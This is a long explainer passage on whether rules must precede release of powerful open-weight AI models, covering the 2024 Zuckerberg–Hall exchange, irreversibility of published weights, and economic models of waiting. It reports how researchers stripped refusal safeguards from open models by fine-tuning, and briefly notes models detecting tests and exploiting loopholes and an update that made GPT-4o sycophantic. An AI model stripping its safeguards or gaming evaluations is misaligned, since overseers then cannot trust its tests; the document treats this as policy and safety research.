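# Whether regulation should come before the release of powerful open AI models: the timing argument and the time needed to build oversight

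## The argument and the dispute it came from

The timing argument is the claim that governments must have working rules in place before a developer openly releases a very powerful AI model, because nobody can take such a release back. It reached a wide audience in January 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, announced that the company would build human-level AI and intended to release it openly. The British computer scientist Wendy Hall responded that releasing it before regulation was in place would be dangerous. She also thought the technology was many years off, which left time to write the rules. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly the technology advances and how quickly governments act.

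### Open-weight models, closed models and AGI

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which then determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers that it or a chosen host controls. Users reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The developer can therefore watch how people use the model, suspend accounts, fix faults as they are discovered and withdraw the model. Releasing an open-weight model means publishing its weights. Anyone can then download them, run them on their own machines and alter them by further training.

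Many people, including Zuckerberg and Hall, say "open source" when they mean open-weight. "Open source" comes from ordinary software, where it carries stricter conditions. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, notes that many dispute whether Meta's Llama models meet those conditions. The timing argument depends on whether the public can get the weights, whatever the release is called.

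Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level. ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, explained it in roughly those words when it covered Zuckerberg's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses a stricter definition in *The Future of AI* (2026), a recorded dialogue with Hall, where he reserves the term for a system that shows every cognitive capability humans have. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary partly because forecasters define it differently.

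### The exchange of January 2024

Zuckerberg posted his announcement on 18 January 2024, according to KTVU's *Mark Zuckerberg plans to build advanced AI, worrying experts* (2024). "Our long-term vision is to build general intelligence, open source it responsibly," he wrote in the caption to his video, which VentureBeat reported the same day. To pursue this goal, Meta was merging the work of two research groups and training Llama 3, the next of its open-weight language models. It expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the preferred hardware for large models, by the end of the year. In the video Zuckerberg said that Meta should make the technology "as widely available as we responsibly can", and ACS noted that the company gave no timeframe. Several large firms were then pursuing artificial general intelligence, but according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, only Zuckerberg said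 he wanted to open-source it. Because he said Meta would do so "responsibly", the company could still hold a model back and would decide for itself when to do that.

Hall, a professor at the University of Southampton who then sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, responded with three distinct claims in comments to the Guardian. On timing, she said the thought of open-source AGI being "released before we have worked out how to ..." was "really very scary", as Futurism quotes her. She also said that it could do a great deal of harm in the wrong hands, and that it was irresponsible for a company even to suggest it.

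She also predicted that the goal was "still many years away", "so we have time to put the regulation systems in place", according to the fuller wording in Silicon UK's *Meta Criticised Over 'Irresponsible' AI Plans*. She thought public safety required people to pursue the work "with some urgency".

The warning about the order of regulation and release would hold even if AGI were a century away. The reassurance depends entirely on the forecast that AGI is "many years" away, which is too vague to make it easy to check later. The call for urgency doesn't contradict that forecast, because work on oversight can be urgent even with many years to go if building it takes about that long.

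Andrew Rogoyski, a director of the Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey, raised the separate question of who should decide. He told the Guardian that open-sourcing AGI could prove "world-saving or catastrophic", and he wanted the choice made "by international consensus, not in the boardroom of a tech giant". KTVU, drawing on the New York Post, reports that he would rather regulators decide than Meta. The difference between the two versions affects timing, because a national regulator can act under one country's law, while an international agreement needs many governments and would probably take longer.

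Not everyone thought there was anything to decide. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Rolling Stone that Zuckerberg's general intelligence was "just as vaporous as the 'metaverse'", the virtual world Meta had named itself after. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended openness at Davos that week, crediting the rapid progress of the previous decade to researchers who shared their work. VentureBeat adds that LeCun had often doubted that AGI would come within five years, a view close to that of Meta's best-known critic.

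### What Hall has said since

Hall had already objected to open release in July 2023, when Meta published Llama 2 and she compared it to giving people "a template to build a nuclear bomb". Yet later that year, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's interview *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS*, she advised against attempting "all-encompassing regulation before we are aware of what we are regulating". She preferred to start with problems that people already understood, especially misinformation. This advice is hard to reconcile with the timing argument, because a rule for AGI written many years ahead would regulate something nobody has yet examined.

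Her later comments on regulation were similarly mixed. In October 2024 she told Linkomies, in *Dame Wendy Hall*, that she favoured Britain's sector-by-sector approach over the European Union's. The following year she told Currie, in *Speaking words of wisdom*, that the EU's AI Act was heavy-handed and stifled innovation, but also that self-regulation would not work and that AI was advancing "in a regulation vacuum". In a January 2025 talk, published as *AI- how we got here* (Hall, 2025), she said that generative AI, which produces text and images, would never be an existential threat by going rogue, though later technology might be.

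Her view on timing has changed little. On 14 April 2026 she gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (transcript published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). She said she believed there was still time, because AI is "not moving as quickly" as Silicon Valley companies "tell us". She wanted to use that time to develop measurements and an assurance industry that tests products before their release. Minutes earlier she had described the current situation as a "wild west" in which companies could release anything to the public, "like we are running an experiment that we cannot undo". She also saw a good deal of marketing in the statement by Anthropic, a leading American developer, that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. She said she would love to let her students use a Chinese open model. Her 2024 objection was evidently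 to the release of a particular kind of future system, rather than to all open-weight models.

In *The Future of AI*, recorded later in 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. Hall rejected the date, but said that if he were right, it would leave four years to sort out global governance. The automatic transcript attributes this passage to Hassabis, but the speaker disputes his forecast, so it is evidently hers. She proposed an independent international agency that both companies and governments would sign up to. Hassabis said ten years would be better than four, and that the institutions for the job did not exist.

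### The argument in numbered steps

Hall was talking to a newspaper and did not set out premises. Her case, filled in with what other supporters of prior regulation have argued, comes to this:

1. Great harm is possible. Some future open-weight model could enable serious harm beyond what people can already do with existing tools.
2. Release is irreversible. Once the weights are public, neither the developer nor a government can recall them.
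3. Present rules are inadequate. The law in force would not stop such a release or keep the harm within bounds.
4. Rules take time. Governments have to write them, staff a regulator and develop the tests it will apply.

Therefore working rules must exist before the release, and the work on them must begin well before that.

The first premise concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could do without it. A model that repeats what any library holds adds little, however alarming its answers look. The second premise concerns the difference between open-weight and closed models. A regulator who comes late to a closed model can still order its developer to change it or shut it off. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, a former Meta employee, gives an example of late action on published weights in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source”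 AI* (Harris, 2023). The creator of GPT-4chan built it on an open-weight model and trained it to produce hate speech. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, eventually took it down after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere.

Silicon UK's account of the law in January 2024 supports the third premise for that date. Governments at the 2023 British AI safety summit had agreed on vetting AI tools before and after release, and the EU was preparing legislation, but implementation was still years away, according to the article.

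People who accept all four premises can still draw conclusions of very different strength. The weak version is that governments should start writing rules now. Even someone who doubts the second premise could agree to this, since starting early takes only some official effort. The strong version is that nobody should release a sufficiently powerful open-weight model until the rules work. In practice, that requires pre-release review, which is testing or approval by a government or an independent body before a model comes out. The strong version also depends on two premises outside the original four, that someone has the power to hold the release back and that the benefits the public loses in the meantime are smaller than the harm avoided. In her remarks to the Guardian, Hall leaned towards the strong version as a standard of conduct for companies, but she did not ask for a law that would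 impose it.

Harris did, six weeks before Zuckerberg's post. He was arguing against exemptions that companies and advocacy groups wanted for open models in the EU's AI Act, and his subject was the models of 2023. He asked governments to pause all new open-weight releases until developers met a list of requirements, including safeguards that a bad actor could not strip out for much less than the cost of training a similar model. A regulator would license models above certain thresholds and could block the rest. Any one criterion would be enough to bring a model in:

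- more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences;
- a training cost above $100,000;
- more than 10 billion parameters;
- better results than current models on standard tests of capability or on tests of risk;
- the ability to produce highly realistic synthetic images, audio or video.

Only part of this is a capability threshold in the strict sense, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Computing power, cost and size are proxies for ability, and Harris set some of those thresholds low. He wrote that training a highly capable model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $100,000 threshold would cover systems far less capable than those Hall had in mind.

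His position was less absolute than the word "pause" suggests. He thought developers should be free to publish a model if they could show it was safe from harmful repurposing. He would also apply nearly all the same rules to closed models, though he admitted that closed developers could meet them more easily. He wanted to use the pause to set deadlines for others, such as requiring social networks to label synthetic media. This is a way to create an adaptation buffer, a period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability in which society can prepare its defences. He also conceded that without international cooperation developers could get round the rules.

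### When rules are in time

Whether a government needs the strong version depends on how three periods compare, each counted from the day when work on a rule begins or from the end of the period before it. Arrival time is the time until some model, open or closed, first has a stated capability. The open-weight lag is the further time until an open-weight model matches a closed one that got there first. Lead time is the time from the start of work on a rule to the day authorities can enforce it. Rules are in time only if

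**lead time < arrival time + open-weight lag**

Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away and that open-weight models follow one year behind. A rule that needs three years is ready with two years to spare. If the government waits three years before it begins, the same rule comes a year late. (The figures are invented for the example.)

Under Zuckerberg's plan of January 2024, if Meta had reached AGI first and published the weights at once, the open-weight lag would have been zero, and regulators would have had only the time until AGI arrived to prepare. Hall's 2026 calculation also has no lag, with AGI arriving in 2030 and four years to prepare. Since Hassabis gives even odds of AGI by 2030, a rule that took effect that year would, with no lag, have about an even chance of coming too late.

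The condition also applies to capabilities other than AGI. Hassabis said in the same dialogue that Mythos had already shown what was coming in cyberattacks and that he worried more about biology. A model can be dangerous in one of these fields while falling well short of human ability in others, and that danger then arrives sooner than any AGI forecast would suggest.

A government that is behind can try to write rules faster or to prolong the open-weight lag, as Harris's pause was meant to do. Having rules in force on time is only a minimum, because they can still require the wrong tests, or apply only to developers in one country when the model is released in another.

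### Meta's course after 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness later in 2024, when he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", chiefly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. Nolan recalls that on a podcast the same year, Zuckerberg conceded that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe.

By July 2025, Zuckerberg was emphasising the exception. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter about AI that surpasses humans in every area, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) read this as a retreat from the pledge of the year before. Zuckerberg cited safety, but Nolan also gives a commercial reason: a company that publishes its best model lets rivals copy it. In 2024, however,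 Zuckerberg had said that Meta could afford this because it did not depend on selling access to models. Whichever reason applied, Meta would still decide what to release, the arrangement Rogoyski had objected to.

The emphasis changed again on 10 August 2026, when Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,500 words, which ThePrint identifies as *The Future Is for Everyone*. He warned against leaving control of superintelligence to a handful of companies, institutions or governments, and argued for open models as the remedy. The Week's *Meta* adds that he suggested ways for government and AI companies to work together on safety testing. On the same day, Meta openly released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta also promised developers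 a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. If that means access through a service, Meta was in practice still following its caution of 2025 by keeping control of its stronger model.

Critics divided much as they had in 2024. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter, partly for defence against AI-assisted hacking, but thought that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, one of them Meta's, hacking other companies. He called on governments to pause advanced AI development. A pause would go further than the strong version of the timing argument, because it would stop developers from building advanced models at all, including those whose weights they never meant to publish.

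## Why a released model cannot be recalled

Few people dispute the second premise of the timing argument, that nobody can recall published weights. Opponents of restriction often cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), but even that paper lists the inability to withdraw access as a distinctive feature of open models. People disagree about how much this matters. A permanent release would do little harm if safeguards inside the model lasted, if courts could contain the copies, or if the model added nothing to what people could already do.

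### From upload to private use

Before uploading a model, the developer can test it further, give a few outsiders access or cancel the release. A government with the legal power can order the developer to wait. Once the files are public, the developer can still take down its download page or post a corrected version, but people who already have the old files can keep using them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 an update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times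 a month.

Other people then post copies on other hosting sites, file-sharing networks and company servers. A developer can ask a host to remove a copy if the model's licence forbids redistribution, but OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss allows redistribution. A government can order hosts in its own territory to delete the files if it can find them.

Some people who download a model fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, and publish the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site carried more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safety controls had been removed. Hugging Face took down one offered for cyberattacks, but many others were still there in November. Policing this many models would be a lot of work for a host, though the labels don't show that a model would be useful in an attack. Casper and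 colleagues add that altered models often pass through several hands in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for any harm.

Once someone runs the model on a private machine, neither the developer nor the host can see what it is doing. The police can seize the computer if they have grounds for a warrant, and a court can punish the owner for a crime, but the authorities would usually learn of the misuse only from its effects.

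*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer of a closed model keeps control of it throughout. According to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the US government used this control in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic found screening users too complex and took both models offline for everyone. In response, some business customers looked more closely at open models, which nobody could take away from them.

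Withdrawing a closed model cannot undo harm already done or erase what users have saved, and it does not stop anyone who has stolen the weights from running the model.

### Whether safeguards survive alteration

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen prompts and responses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave those filters out. Only a safeguard built into the weights would be part of every copy.

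In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how well such safeguards hold. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' syndicated version of the FT's report, says that the FT removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused to discuss.

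The maker of one removal tool told the FT that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, but he is the only source for these figures. Google said that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models rigorously before launch.

The test shows how quickly a model's refusals can be removed. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, and the report does not establish that the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

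*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison, subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions that other researchers had specially hardened. At least one attack succeeded on every model while leaving most of its general ability intact. On a 0-to-1 scale of compliance with harmful requests, every model's worst result was above 0.74. The models were fairly small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

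A company that discovers a customer has stripped the safeguards from its closed model through fine-tuning can close the customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that removing safeguards is far cheaper when weights are public, and irreversible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open releases leaves the underlying weakness in place, since many companies let customers fine-tune closed models and researchers have stripped safeguards that way. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also holds that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. The two kinds of model may start out equally vulnerable, but a company can cut off access only to a model it hosts itself.

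### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to recover it. If the relevant texts were left out of the training data, the attacker has to teach the model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving them out makes a safeguard last longer.

Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on the full text and others on text filtered to remove biology that might be relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. To measure the effect safely, they tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, but the researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated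 subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training data might be harder to get, since the data and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also did nothing to stop a model from using dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool, though they note that a person could have used the search tool without the model.

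Later studies have found larger effects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens rather than whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, at 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression of the subject during training. With both methods, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone.

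Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning specialised biological models on the excluded data restored almost all of their lost performance, although larger models needed more computing power. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or even reverse depending on the mathematical form in which the same model was stored. They concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. Their runs lasted only 293 steps, so they do not settle what happens over 10,000.

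The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising and apparently more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks it among the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make removing them burdensome.

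Filtering would still keep out attackers with little money or skill, but it cannot replace the ability to recall a model. It also takes place before training, so a government that wants to require it has to do so before the developer starts training, which may be months before release.

### Assuming that the safeguards fail

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would get past the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model could then become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an expert attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals without harming its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cyberattack, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

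In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss generally matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. The cyber training barely improved its performance. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers supplied hints.

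Filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that cut. *Deep Ignorance* used a much more thorough filter.

The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it published an outline of its method and a list of weaknesses. One weakness was that the researchers had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so they had underestimated what those models could do. The comparison also dates from mid-2025, and the researchers expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

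### Encryption software and printable guns

Governments have tried before to restrict files after publication. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported PGP without a licence. They closed the case in early 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had sold the program's complete source code as a book, and the investigation had done nothing to remove the copies already in circulation.

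The second case moved faster. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it considered whether posting them broke arms export rules. Defense Distributed complied, but copies were already circulating on file-sharing sites.

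Five years later the department settled a lawsuit and agreed to let the group publish. Several states then won a court order blocking publication online, and Wilson responded by selling the files directly to American customers.

In both cases the government could act against a named person or website, but the files remained available. The cases are weaker evidence that permanence leads to disaster. The US government later relaxed its encryption rules, and strong encryption became normal in online banking and shopping. Someone who downloads a gun file still has to make the gun, and laws on possessing firearms apply however the owner got it. The first premise of the timing argument, that some future model could do great harm, therefore needs separate evidence.

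Language models differ from both kinds of file in two ways. The largest models need expensive hardware, whereas PGP ran on a home computer of the 1990s, and this gives governments another place to intervene. But people can also extend a model's abilities by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools, so it may later do more than it could on the day of release.

### What authorities can still reach

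A Tech Policy Press writer critical of restriction notes that two million open models are already on Hugging Face, that many run on a laptop, and that there is "no single kill switch to throw". This is true of the collection as a whole, but less true of the strongest models. The same article mentions a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and need the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much equipment, so most users would have to rent it or use a company that runs the model for them.

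A government can therefore still put pressure on three kinds of business:

- Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove files, block searches for them and close the accounts of people who post them. This makes a model harder to find, especially for a casual user.
- Cloud providers can refuse to run a named model or cut off a customer who misuses it. They could not easily recognise an altered copy under another name, and they would need to look more closely at what customers do on rented machines.
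- Companies that build a model into their products have offices, bank accounts and reputations to protect. A regulator can forbid them to use it, or make them answer for the harm.

These measures work best on people who were already likely to obey the law. They could end most commercial use of a faulty model, which would be enough if the fault were, for example, bad medical advice. They would do little to stop a small group from planning an attack with a copy on its own hardware. Because smaller models keep improving, such a group also needs less powerful hardware each year to get the same level of ability.

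### The marginal-risk objection

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues accept that release is irreversible but deny that this alone justifies restriction. What matters to them is the marginal risk of the release. They set out six steps for anyone who claims that open models create a danger:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how great the risk is without open models.
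3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Show how much open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies, they found that most of the studies were incomplete. Many had shown that a model could produce alarming text but had not checked whether a search engine would have served as well. They did find that open models increased the risk from fake intimate images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

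The objection is strong when an equally capable model is already public, because holding back a second one protects nobody. But this is a consequence of irreversibility, since the first model became a permanent part of the baseline when its weights went online.

The main reply is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous when it scores 50 on some test, and that the best open-weight model scores 30. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores four points more than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, yet the fifth model scores 50. Wallace and colleagues, who had relied on marginal risk to defend the release of gpt-oss, gave the same warning. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases would not bring open models to a high or critical level without any clear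 jump.

A regulator could still use marginal risk but measure every new model against a fixed baseline, such as what was possible on a set date. Or it could set a capability threshold that applies regardless of what is already available. Either rule would catch the fifth developer in the example. With a threshold, though, the regulator might later have to block a model that adds nothing to what the public already has, and it would need another reason for doing so.

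### The monitoring that NTIA proposed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered these arguments in a July 2024 report. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. According to *MAIAM*'s summary, it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as their capabilities grew. Officials would collect evidence about risks, judge it against indicators chosen in advance, and respond if it crossed a threshold, if necessary by restricting access to the weights. Whether a government should wait for evidence when a mistake is irreversible is a separate question, but the NTIA's advice clearly depended on someone monitoring the models.

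The government built part of the first stage, but there is little public sign that it built the rest of the system. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September the centre published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People could already download those models, so the tests could inform users and officials but could not prevent the release.

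Policy had meanwhile moved towards promoting open-source and open-weight AI, which the AI Action Plan of July 2025 made one of the administration's main priorities, VentureBeat reported that month. In 2026 the government set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. Little is known about it, but according to MacCarthy (2026) it apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. If so, the review covers models that their developers could still withdraw, while Chinese open models and American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI can reach the US market without an independent check first.

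## Whether to set rules before or after the evidence is in

The NTIA's advice, to gather evidence first and restrict open weights only if that proves necessary, is one answer to a problem that David Collingridge of the University of Aston described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. Once it is in wide use, they can see the effects, but so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. Hall had the difficulty of early prediction in mind in 2023, when she advised against all-encompassing regulation of something nobody yet understood.

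Most control over an open-weight model is lost on the day of its release, rather than over years as with most technologies, but users keep discovering what the model can do for months afterward. A government that relies on evidence from public use can therefore apply that evidence to the next release, but not to the model already released.

Collingridge recommended trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that people find mistakes quickly and lose little from them. He advised against technologies that make this impossible. Open release fits part of his advice, since thousands of independent people can examine the model, but its developer cannot correct the copies they hold.

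The *International AI Safety Report* series describes the AI version of the problem, which its 2026 edition calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an assessment by 96 experts, needed an update before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model before the report came out in January. In a late note, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He had no information that could confirm or rule out major new risks.

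Both dilemmas show that a government can err in either direction. They don't show which error is worse.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed that question for decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building cannot be undone, so an owner who waits keeps both choices open. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has additional value because the owner can act on the new information. This is called option value (Arrow and Fisher called their version quasi-option value), and it exists even for an owner who is indifferent to risk.

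A small example with illustrative numbers shows how this applies to a model release. Suppose that a model will be useful for two periods and brings the public a benefit of 1 in each, but releasing it has a 5 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm of 30.

Releasing the model now is worth 2 − (0.05 × 30) = 0.5. That is more than zero, so a regulator who had to decide once and for all would allow it. But waiting is better if the regulator can use one period to learn for certain whether the model is dangerous, then release it only if it is safe. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

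Now suppose that the developer can recall the model after one period, and that recall limits the harm to 10. If the model is safe, the public gets 2. If it is dangerous, the public gets one period's benefit but suffers the harm, for a net payoff of −9. Releasing now is worth (0.95 × 2) − (0.05 × 9) = 1.45, so the regulator should no longer wait.

Finally, suppose again that recall is impossible, but the regulator learns nothing by waiting. When the second period begins, the danger is still 5 per cent and only one period's benefit is left. Release would then be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the regulator never allows it. Waiting is therefore worth 0, which is less than the 0.5 from releasing now.

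| Assumption | Release now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible, waiting reveals the truth | 0.5 | 0.95 | Wait |
| Recall possible after one period | 1.45 | 0.95 | Release now |
| Harm is irreversible, waiting reveals nothing | 0.5 | 0 | Release now |

So irreversibility justifies a delay only if somebody uses the time to find out, fairly reliably, whether the model is dangerous. If tests never wrongly flag a safe model as dangerous, waiting in the first case is better than immediate release only when the tests catch at least 69 per cent of dangerous models. Real tests may not be that good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

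The example also leaves out other developers. If one of them publishes an equally capable model during the wait, the harm can happen anyway.

### Learning that comes with time

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. Their model rests on these assumptions:

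- Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and nobody knows at the start which it will be.
- If disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, which is greater the more powerful the technology has become.
- Some of those sectors cannot switch back.
- Society learns only from the passage of time. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

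The last assumption works as follows. Suppose people begin with a 20 per cent fear that a disaster is coming, and that, if it is, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of striking each year. After ten quiet years the fear should have fallen to about 8 per cent. (These figures, too, are only illustrative.)

A sector should adopt the new technology once

**gain now > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped**

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the old technology's output, which the sector would give up permanently, and the lasting damage from the new technology.

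Adoption should therefore be gradual and start where the potential damage is smallest. Under fairly weak conditions, it should also stay slow for a long time and speed up only when people are nearly sure that no disaster is coming.

A less obvious result is that a faster-growing technology should, after some initial period, spread more slowly if its potential damage is large. This is because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay loses relatively little of the total benefit when most of it lies far in the future. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year and the benefits grow by 1 per cent a year, a year's delay loses about 4 per cent of their total value, compared with about 1 per cent if the benefits grow by 4 per cent a year.

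Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government cannot set such taxes, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In the formula, a higher chance of being trapped always means later adoption, so it supports more caution about published weights than about a hosted service. The recommended policy is harder to apply to published weights, because a government can let shops use an open-weight model before hospitals do, but it cannot make criminals wait. The two economists call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret its conclusions with caution.

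### Learning that comes with use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, answered an earlier version of their paper by changing the assumption about learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the planner discovers harm only if people use the technology, and discovery becomes more likely the more they use it. Gans calls the alternative, in which knowledge arrives without any use, "lab learning".

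In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, looks for signs of harm, and then chooses again. If AI is harmful, the damage outweighs the benefit, so a planner who knew this would be right to stop.

When the planner can reverse adoption, trying the technology widely at once can be right even if the odds look poor. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 10 per period, and the chance of harm is 15 per cent. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.5. But by its end the planner knows the truth and continues only if AI is safe. If results in the second period count for 90 per cent of those in the first, it adds 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the whole trial is worth 0.265. With these figures, which are again invented, it stays worthwhile up to a risk of about 17 per cent. (That limit follows from Gans's payoff formula; the condition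 printed in his January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus.)

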